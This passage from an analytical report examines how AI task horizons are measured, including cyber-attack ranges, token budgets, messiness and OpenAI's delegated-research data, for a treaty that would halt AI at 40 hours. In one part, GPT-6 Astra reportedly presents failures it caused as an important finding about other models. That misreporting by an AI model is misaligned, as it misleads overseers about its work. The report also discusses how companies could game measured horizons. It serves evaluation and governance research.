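Peters's work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, as Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, so the nonprofit's 2026 study is a successor to the 2025 one rather than an independent check. The 2026 study used 291 tasks and relied on ten professional security experts for the human times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024.

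AISI's series uses a stricter 80% success rate. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and the rest have times estimated by experts. Each attempt may use at most 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

| Study | Tasks | Source of human times | Success rate | Latest horizon | Doubling time |
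|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov, May 2025 | 62 | Median competitor | 50% | About 1 hour | Not estimated |
| Peters, July 2025 | Five benchmarks | Competition times and AI-assisted estimates | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 | Ten professionals | 50% | About 3 hours with 2 million tokens, 10.5 hours with 10 million | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, May 2026 | 70 in a related comparison | Timed experts for over a third, estimates for the rest | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5; newest models at the suite's limit | 4.7 months, before the newest models |

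In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it did not depend on one unusual result. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

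### Close to software

Cyber and software horizons have grown at similar rates. AISI calculated that METR's 80% software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber.

The horizons for cyber-attack and software tasks are also closer to each other than those for software and computer use. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite and 3.2 hours on the Lyptus tasks, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*. But the Lyptus figure comes from runs limited to two million tokens. With ten million, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If Opus 4.6 gained in the same proportion, its horizon would reach nearly 11 hours, almost closing the gap.

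The comparison is rougher for Sonnet 4.5. METR's 50% horizons of 122 and 164 minutes on general software tasks imply an 80% horizon of roughly 20 to 41 minutes, while AISI's figure for cyber tasks is 16 minutes under a tight token limit. An agreement that measured cyber tasks instead of general software tasks might therefore stop training at about the same time, if it gave the agents a generous token budget.

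### More computing, longer horizons

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which the institute and the security testing company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

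AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. By METR's formula, at the usual slope, the larger budget would make its horizon about 11 times longer. If a treaty named the tasks and the number of hours but not the token budget, two measurements of the same model's horizon could differ by a factor of about 11.

A fixed budget doesn't fully solve this, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. Under a low limit, the measured horizon grows more slowly than the models' real ability. AISI still limits its tests to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but a halt based on the same series would begin late, since real attackers have no such limit.

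Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token budget grows, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An agreement could set each model's budget at the point where this cost is lowest. A determined attacker might still pay for a larger budget, since AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

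AISI notes that METR's results suggest extra computing may not lengthen horizons as much for all software engineering tasks.

### Outgrowing the tests

AISI's narrow suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five in every attempt with the limit, and the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed it. The suite cannot show how quickly either model's success rate would fall on longer tasks, so a government could not use it to determine whether either model had reached a 40-hour task horizon.

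Models are also reaching the maximum score on public benchmarks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39%. METR's formula gives no finite horizon for a score of 100%, and a horizon of about 60% of the typical task's length for a score of 39%. The score may have dropped because the newer flaws are harder, or because the model had seen the older ones in training. Cyber testers at least have a steady supply of new flaws to replace old ones, but each replacement would change the difficulty of the suite, and someone would have to time people on the new tasks.

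Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes harder tasks, which test whether a model can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the first three groups. Apart from the Elite group, the labels were a poor guide to what these models could do, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. If the labels reflect how long people need, a curve that predicts success from human time would fit these results badly.

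Cyber ranges are long enough to be useful, but AISI does not calculate horizons from them because there are very few. An early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour range, in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed it in six of ten. If that range were the whole suite, METR's formula would put the horizon at 7.5 hours for the early version and 32 hours for the later one. Chance could account for much of the difference, since each version had only ten attempts. The difference also suggests that an agreement should require tests of each new version of a model, not only each release.

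In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 23 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI took five months to build the range, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Success went from zero to 100% between models released a few months apart, so a trigger based on this range would have given governments almost no warning.

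Zero Energy's difficulty is also hard to express in hours, because its designers did not plant a route and so cannot estimate how long an expert would take to follow one. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, are the AI's time, not a person's. The AI's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

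#### Nobody on guard

No security team watched the Zero Energy network or responded to the attack, so an agent could try one approach after another without anyone noticing. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users. A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped design the range, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thinks the latest models could probably compromise some British company networks, although defenders would likely be able to detect the attacks.

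Leaving out defenders makes the measured ability too high, while tight token limits make it too low. Nobody has shown that these errors cancel out. Adding defenders would make the tests more realistic, but each task's difficulty would then depend on how good the defenders were, which is another problem for a treaty. RAND points out that AI may also be helping defenders, so even a range with the same network and the same number of steps could become harder over time.

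### Governments as testers

AISI's series is the closest existing precedent for the testing that a horizon treaty would need. AISI, a government body, chose the tasks, obtained the human times, ran the models and published a growth rate. It also had access that ordinary customers lack. It tested an early version of Mythos Preview before release, and the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, a refusal to help would have counted as a failure, and a company could have shortened its model's measured horizon by training it to refuse. Testing without safeguards also makes sense because the NCSC expects open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards, to reach comparable ability during 2027.

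Britain and the United States have already tested a model together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from AISI and its American counterpart for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, including a comparison with other models on ExploitBench. But the two countries share intelligence, so their cooperation is weak evidence that rivals could agree on a test. AISI also keeps many of its tasks private. A rival government would have to either accept British results on tasks it could not inspect or see the tasks, which it could then pass to its own AI companies for training.

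## Messy work and tasks that need judgement

Most tests of AI leave out some of the difficulty of real work. A simulated network without defenders is easier to attack than a real one, METR writes its tasks so that an agent can tell what counts as success, and physicists choose a calculation before the agent sees it. METR calls the features of real work that tests usually lack "messiness", which includes unclear goals, missing context, other people and slow feedback. If messiness greatly shortens AI's task horizons, a halt set at 40 hours on tasks without it would begin well before AI could do a typical 40-hour job.

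### Scoring the mess

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for AI than METR's own tasks. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every feature it had. For example, a task gets a point if it comes from real life, if the situation is new, if the surroundings change while the agent works, if the agent has to coordinate with others in real time, or if someone can exploit the agent's weak moves. Other features make errors more serious: the agent cannot easily start again, can do irreversible damage, or has a limited supply of something it needs.

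Five features make it harder to know whether the work is good. The instructions may not explain the scoring, the scoring may not be fully automatic, and the agent may have no way to check its own answer. It may be unclear what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, or the solution may have to work in situations that the instructions don't cover. A task also scores points if the agent has to seek information, modify itself or improve its own skills.

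METR's tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict. For models released up to early 2025, each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. An agent that would otherwise succeed half the time would succeed about 18% of the time on tasks four points messier than average. At METR's usual slope, that makes its horizon about six times shorter, so 40 hours would become less than seven. This conversion is rough, but it stays within the range of messiness that METR tested.

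Kwa and colleagues also compared progress on messier and cleaner tasks and found similar trends, although agents started from a lower level on the messier ones. This result is a good reason to treat a long horizon on clean tasks as a warning about messy ones. It is weaker evidence about work as messy as a research paper, since no task in the comparison was nearly that messy. The messiness score also weights every feature equally, although coordinating with other people could be a much bigger obstacle than guessing how the work will be scored.

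In a later note on the limits of the method, METR says that most months-long projects require collaboration, while its tasks are self-contained and never involve a continuing exchange with a person. If an AI had a three-year horizon, METR's results would not show whether it could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone. The same problem arises at 40 hours, because few employees work a whole week without asking anyone a question.

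### Passing the tests and passing review

A program can check whether code runs correctly, but a project's maintainers also care whether it is readable, has documentation and fits the rest of the project. METR therefore distinguishes automatic scoring from holistic scoring, in which people judge whether the work is usable as it stands.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a small study in which METR gave an AI agent real tasks from a trial of experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. This may help explain why developers in the trial took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, even though they thought the tools were making them faster.

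METR followed this up in 2026 by asking maintainers to review code changes that agents from 2024 and 2025 had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Suppose an agent passes the tests on half of all 40-hour tasks, and reviewers then reject half of the work that passed. Its success rate on those tasks falls to 25%, and its 50% horizon falls from 40 hours to about 11, using METR's usual slope. This assumes reviewers reject a smaller share of the passing work on shorter tasks. If they rejected half of it at every length, no agent could succeed more than half the time, and a 50% horizon would not exist.

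These comparisons may underrate the agents. A developer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again, but an agent in a test may get only one attempt. Maintainers also send back plenty of human-written code. In a fair comparison, maintainers would grade human and AI work without knowing which was which.

It is also unclear which kind of scoring better reflects danger. A software company needs code that its staff can maintain for years, but an attacker needs a program that works once, and an AI researcher can learn a lot from an experiment whose code nobody would want to keep. Passing the tests may be enough for the attacker and the researcher. Holistic scoring would measure usefulness to an employer more accurately, but a treaty that used it might start the halt after AI had become dangerous.

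### Epoch AI's own work

Holistic scoring can also cover work other than software. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It graded the results as it would grade an employee's, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both available by September 2026, had the highest average score, 65%.

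Hong and colleagues consider a 65% score a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to look at when it designed a graphic, but it put so much information in the chart that readers would have struggled to see the point, whereas a human designer produced a simple chart.

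Both models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out. The missing 35% may therefore be much harder than the 65% they achieved.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a further round from November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models met the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to keep human graders for the holistic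 scoring.

Converting Epoch's results into a number of hours requires deciding what counts as success. If work must meet the full standard to pass, the models passed no tasks and METR's formula gives no horizon above zero. If the average rubric score counts as the success rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's horizon is about twice the length of a typical task, and Fable 5.2's is almost six times that length.

Epoch's way of maintaining its tests would also cause problems in a treaty. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping solved tasks makes sense for finding out what AI still can't do, but a suite that loses each task as soon as models master it will always produce low scores, and a cutoff based on it might never be reached.

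### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR has begun testing judgement directly. Its November 2026 update covers the longer tasks of TH2 and work for which no program can determine the right answer. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's title that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This test probably uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) included in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

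METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, so a design can presumably clear the bar without being useful. An agreement that included such a test would have to say whether it required models to clear the bar or to produce useful designs, because models have arguably already done the first and have not done the second.

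Reading and scoring an argument presumably takes a person minutes, while AI can complete software projects that take people about a week. If models still do worse than people at the short task, its difficulty depends little on how long it takes, and we would learn very little by fitting a curve to human times. Designing a good evaluation takes much longer, but most of its value may come from the choice of what to test, and the time that takes can vary widely. An expert could make a good choice in an afternoon or still not have made one after a month.

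Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Grading is one likely obstacle, since these tests depend on what a small group of researchers thinks is useful, and METR's contractors disagreed considerably even when they graded ordinary code. A government that wanted to avoid a halt could say that METR's staff had poor judgement about evaluations, and no calculation could disprove that claim.

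Still, AI could plausibly be weaker at this kind of work, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the result quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a new research direction, since nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. If AI companies found a way to train models on such choices, horizons on judgement tasks could rise suddenly, and the past trend would give little warning.

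### Running a company for 500 days

Messy work can sometimes be scored without human graders. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with no customers and $1 million. The score is the cash left at the end, and the simulation stops early if the company goes bankrupt.

The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and customer support, and negotiates with large clients. It can search the company's records and read simulated social media, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. It has to infer both from complaints and cancellations, which often come long after the decision that caused them. Meanwhile, the economy changes, customers' preferences drift, and competitors catch up.

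Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, all available by summer 2026, finished any run with more than the initial $1 million. None of the three made a profit consistently, and all of them did worse than a simple rule-based program that used no language model. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early, became passive once it had plenty of cash, and then lost every customer halfway through. Fable 5 had fewer customers but kept adjusting its strategy and held on to them.

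METR measures a task's length by how long a person would take to do it, so 500 simulated days don't make a 500-day task. The simulation runs in about 71 weekly rounds, and the agent can take any number of actions in each. The task would take a person about 71 hours if each week's decisions took an hour, and almost 570 if they took a full working day. The result also depends on the pass mark, because some runs pass if the agent only has to avoid losing money, but none pass if it has to beat the fixed rules.

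Chen and colleagues' simulation scores unusually high on messiness for a test that a program can grade. A program can grade it because a company has a simple numerical goal. Chen and colleagues avoided using a language model to play the customers because in Vending-Bench, an earlier business simulation, an AI supplier could reward an agent for unrealistic promises. Two governments could run the same simulation and get comparable scores. But AI companies could also train their models on it, and a model that had learned the rules of one artificial market might not be good at running a real business.

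### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

AI companies can avoid artificial tasks by recording what happens when their own staff use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that the company's staff delegate to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for work that needed no human intervention. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

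OpenAI did not time anyone doing these tasks. Its earlier report with the same main title, published in September, explains that the company grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated the method for the November figures.

METR's formula can turn the two bands into a rough horizon. The geometric middle of the shorter band is about 2.8 hours and that of the longer band about 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart. The slope is therefore the difference between the logarithms of the odds of success in the two bands. For October,

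β = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ 0.46

log2 h = log2 2.83 + ln(0.46/0.54)/0.46 ≈ 1.15

which gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The same steps for March give about 50 minutes:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
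| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon stayed near 15 minutes. By contrast, METR has found very similar trends at the two success rates on its own task suite. One explanation for the difference is that agents got better at long research tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

The figures for 80% are too uncertain to confirm this. Each curve is based on only two points, and an 80% horizon of about a quarter of an hour is far below the shorter band. If the two October success rates were each off by one percentage point, in opposite directions, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 25 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay between about 1.9 and 2.4 hours. The equivalent 80% range for March is 6 to 21 minutes, so the 80% horizon may have grown substantially or even shrunk.

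#### A changing mix of tasks

OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they had learned which jobs suit agents, the agents would have succeeded more often even if the models had not improved. If they had given better models harder jobs of the same length, the figures would understate the improvement. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but a fixed set of tasks doesn't reflect how people's work changes over the years.

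How often agents succeed depends heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. If both kinds of job took people equally long, the horizon for monitoring would be about 16 times as long under METR's formula at its usual slope. A company whose staff used agents mostly for monitoring would therefore appear to have far more capable AI than one whose staff used the same agents mostly to write serving code.

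The measured horizon also depends on whether successes with human help count. In the September report, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that were still true in October, agents would have succeeded on more than 70% of those tasks when help was allowed, compared with 35% alone. At METR's usual slope, counting the assisted successes would make the horizon at least five times longer.

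This probably explains most of the apparent conflict between these figures and OpenAI's claim in the same September report that it had achieved an automated "research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's messiness score is higher for tasks that are less clearly defined, and OpenAI's unassisted success rate measures how often the system succeeds without human direction.

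OpenAI's staff had complaints similar to those of Epoch's graders. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which they criticised the agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. High-level planning was still a very small part of researchers' use of agents in August.

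### A gap of 33 to 41 times

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are misleading. He says task horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than the real ones inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate, and 41 times longer than those inside Google. The Google figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, an October 2026 model.

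Naam also compares both companies with the most capable AI available on 1 September, whose 80% horizon he estimates at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so their horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

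The horizons on the benchmark side of these comparisons are Naam's values, extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR did not measure them, and critics have objected that the index may not be the right measure. It can mislead for a particular model. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Converting GPT-6 Astra's overall score into hours of software work would therefore credit it partly for being good at mathematics.

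The figure of 26.7 hours looks too high. At METR's usual slope, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, three times the working week that METR's longer tasks suggest for GPT-6 Astra. Starting from a working week instead gives an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam's estimate of 33 doesn't depend on the index being accurate.

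The gap depends more on the choice of an 80% success rate. At 50%, a working week is only about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data. The gap is larger at 80% because success falls more gradually as tasks get longer in the company's records than in METR's tests, so the agents fail surprisingly often even on short tasks.

#### Tasks that nobody could finish

Some of those failures may not be the agents' fault, because real requests can be impossible to complete without help. A file may be missing, the agent may lack permission to use a machine, or the researcher may have asked for something that can't be done. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but OpenAI's researchers have no reason to do the same with their requests, because they often discover the obstacle only after the agent has failed.

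Suppose a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible at every length. Among the remaining tasks, the October success rates would be 57.5% and 43.75%. The 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to 4.1 hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. The gap between OpenAI's records and METR's longer tasks would then be about tenfold at both the 50% and 80% horizons. If more than a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent would score below 80% on the full set and so have no 80% horizon.

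The true share is unknown. OpenAI could estimate it by giving a random sample of the same requests to people who had only the information the agents had. Until a company does this, the 50% figures are safer to use, since impossible tasks affect them less.

#### Whose agents, and which jobs

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so those two companies' records don't show what the best AI can do. To account for a 33-fold gap, Anthropic's models would need a lead of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling. Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in Epoch's test corresponds to a horizon only about three times longer, which would leave most of the gap unexplained.

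Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, so the comparison remains one-sided. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, but The Rundown AI points out that this is not a success rate. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detail than OpenAI.

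What people choose to delegate could bias the results either way. Researchers are unlikely to give an agent work they are sure it will fail, so the records leave out many of the tasks that AI does worst. This would make the real gap even larger than Naam's figure. But an attempt takes the researcher little effort, and people running several agents can try jobs with a poor chance of success. If they kept moving to harder work as the models improved, success rates could stay almost level while the agents became much more capable.

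The evidence supports Naam's main point that horizons on clean tasks overstate what AI does unaided in real research, probably by about ten times or more. It gives much less support to the claim that real ability is growing slowly, because the 80% figures are uncertain and the tasks keep changing. The recorded horizon also depends on which jobs staff delegate, so a company approaching a treaty's 40-hour limit could keep its recorded horizon short by encouraging staff to give agents harder jobs.

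## When one cutoff would be crossed on different suites

OpenAI's records of delegated research give a horizon of about two hours in October 2026. METR's longer tasks give about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a month earlier. A 40-hour cutoff would therefore already have started a halt if a treaty used METR's tasks, but not if it used OpenAI's. The length of the wait on any suite depends on its present horizon and its doubling time:

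time to crossing = doubling time × log2(cutoff ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. An agent with a five-hour horizon needs three doublings to reach 40 hours, which would take a year at four months each. To compare two suites, subtract one crossing time from the other. If horizons double equally fast on both, the cutoff cancels out:

delay between suites = doubling time × log2(longer horizon ÷ shorter horizon)

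Both formulas assume that the doubling time stays the same.

### The view from March 2025

Suppose governments had agreed on a 40-hour cutoff in March 2025. Around then, METR put the software horizon at about 100 minutes, with a recent doubling time of about four months and a long-run doubling time of seven. Forty hours is 24 times 100 minutes, or about 4.6 doublings. Agents would reach the cutoff after 18 months, in September 2026, if the horizon doubled every four months, or after 32 months, in November 2027, if it doubled every seven.

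The starting figure was slightly high. The best model METR had measured by March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 56 minutes. o3, with a horizon close to 100 minutes, came out in April. Starting from 56 minutes would add three months to the faster forecast and six to the slower one.

The horizon for computer use was about two minutes, so it needed 10.2 doublings to reach the cutoff. That would take 41 months at the four-month rate, until August 2028, or about six years at the seven-month rate. METR thought that even fields where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes might approach horizons of days to weeks within five years, which is between those two estimates.

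The formula may overstate this wait, because it treats every doubling as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's software tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Agents starting at two minutes have to cross that range, which accounts for almost 16 of the formula's 41 months. If computer-use tasks showed a similar pattern, agents might cross it much sooner, but nobody has tested this.

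### What happened to the forecasts

The first check on the software forecast came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The four-month rate predicted a horizon of about four hours by then, and the seven-month rate predicted 2 hours 44 minutes. METR measured about 2 hours 17 minutes, below both. In January 2026, METR revised its task suite and raised its estimate for the same model to 3 hours 34 minutes, close to the faster forecast. Someone checking the treaty's timetable in 2025 with the best data available would have wrongly concluded that the horizon was behind both forecasts.

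That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. At these rates, starting from GPT-5's original horizon, agents would reach 40 hours in February, September and December 2027 respectively. Greenblatt also recalled reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that summer. At that pace, agents would have reached 40 hours around January 2026.

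Later models followed the four-month forecast closely. It predicted 11 hours for February 2026, against about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 38 hours for September, against about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. The seven-month forecast gave five hours and ten hours for the same months. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, even starting from the newest model.

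The evidence is too uncertain to support so close a match. Faisal's figure of a working week comes from a different suite, where most of the human times are estimates. If those times were off by a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's test, the doubling time since March 2025 could be anywhere from 3.1 to 5.3 months. Even 5.3 months is well below the seven months in the slower forecast.

A longer series gives a similar date. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will start building software instead of buying it, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) calculate a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. Starting from 100 minutes, the horizon would cross the cutoff in late October 2026 at that rate, about a month after the four-month forecast.

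METR published its figure about two months after GPT-6 Astra's release. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon of the best models grows by almost half in two months, so a halt triggered by the published result would have begun when that horizon was closer to 60 hours than 40.

Computer use also progressed about as fast as forecast. The four-month rate predicted a horizon of 45 minutes for September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1's results on OSWorld 2.0 that month imply one between 44 and 65 minutes, depending on the slope. This is only rough support, because the original forecast came from a different benchmark with much shorter tasks, but it suggests that agents' horizons did not grow unusually fast between two and 30 minutes.

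### Crossing dates from the latest figures

The table lists the March 2025 forecasts beside dates calculated from the most recent horizons. The ranges show how the dates shift when specific assumptions change, and are not confidence intervals.

| Suite | Starting point | Doubling time | 40 hours reached | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 100 minutes, March 2025 | 4 months | September 2026 | November 2027 at seven months |
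| OSWorld | 2 minutes, March 2025 | 4 months | August 2028 | Early 2031 at seven months |
| Driving | 42 minutes (assumed), March 2025 | 20 months | December 2034 | April 2033 to August 2036 if the horizon is wrong by a factor of two |
| METR's longer tasks | About 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | September 2026 | May 2026 to January 2027 if human times are wrong by a factor of 2.3 |
| Lyptus cyber tasks, 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours, February 2026 | 5.7 months | January 2027 | November 2026 at AISI's rate; November 2027 with 2 million tokens |
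| OSWorld 2.0, every checkpoint met | 65 minutes, September 2026 | 3.6 months (assumed) | April 2028 | June 2027 with partial credit; January 2030 at a slope of 0.3 and seven months |
| OpenAI's delegated research, no human help | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | 5 months | July 2028 | December 2027 to October 2029 if each success rate is off by one point |
| Physics calculations | 720 hours, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Already passed | Still passed, at 180 hours, if a typical problem takes two hours |

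METR's previous suite is unreliable above 16 hours, but its trend can still be extrapolated. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and using the suite's doubling time of 131 days again gives a crossing date of September 2026. However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, so the crossing could fall anywhere from before the model's release to early 2027.

Cutting the token budget from ten million tokens to two million would delay the cyber crossing by ten months, even with the same models and tasks. The newest models have outperformed AISI's trend, so agents with a large budget may already have passed 40 hours.

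OpenAI's delegated tasks need about 4.2 doublings to reach the cutoff, which take 21 months at five months each. The five-month doubling time is a weak estimate. If each of the four percentages behind it were off by one point, the doubling time could be as short as 3.4 months or as long as 8.4. The wait would then be between 14 and 36 months.

If a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible for people too, removing them would both raise October's horizon to 4.1 hours and shorten the doubling time to about four months. Agents would then reach a 40-hour horizon after 13 months instead of 21.

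If a treaty required 80% success on these tasks, its signatories would have almost no idea when the halt would begin. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, and at that rate it would take more than a decade to reach 40 hours. With errors of one percentage point, it could take less than two years, or the horizon might not be growing at all.

If a horizon is wrong by some factor, the crossing date moves by the same number of months whether the cutoff is near or far, which is not true of an error in the doubling time. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, which had inflated some horizons, shifted dates by just over a month at today's growth rate. Counting people's failed attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, would make a crossing one to two months earlier.

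An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more when AI is further from the cutoff. If the true doubling time were 10% longer, the March 2025 date for software would slip by less than two months, and the date for computer use would slip by four. Forecasts are therefore least dependable for the suites on which AI has the furthest to go, and a government that chose such a suite to gain time could not be sure how much it had gained.

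### Fixed delays and growing ones

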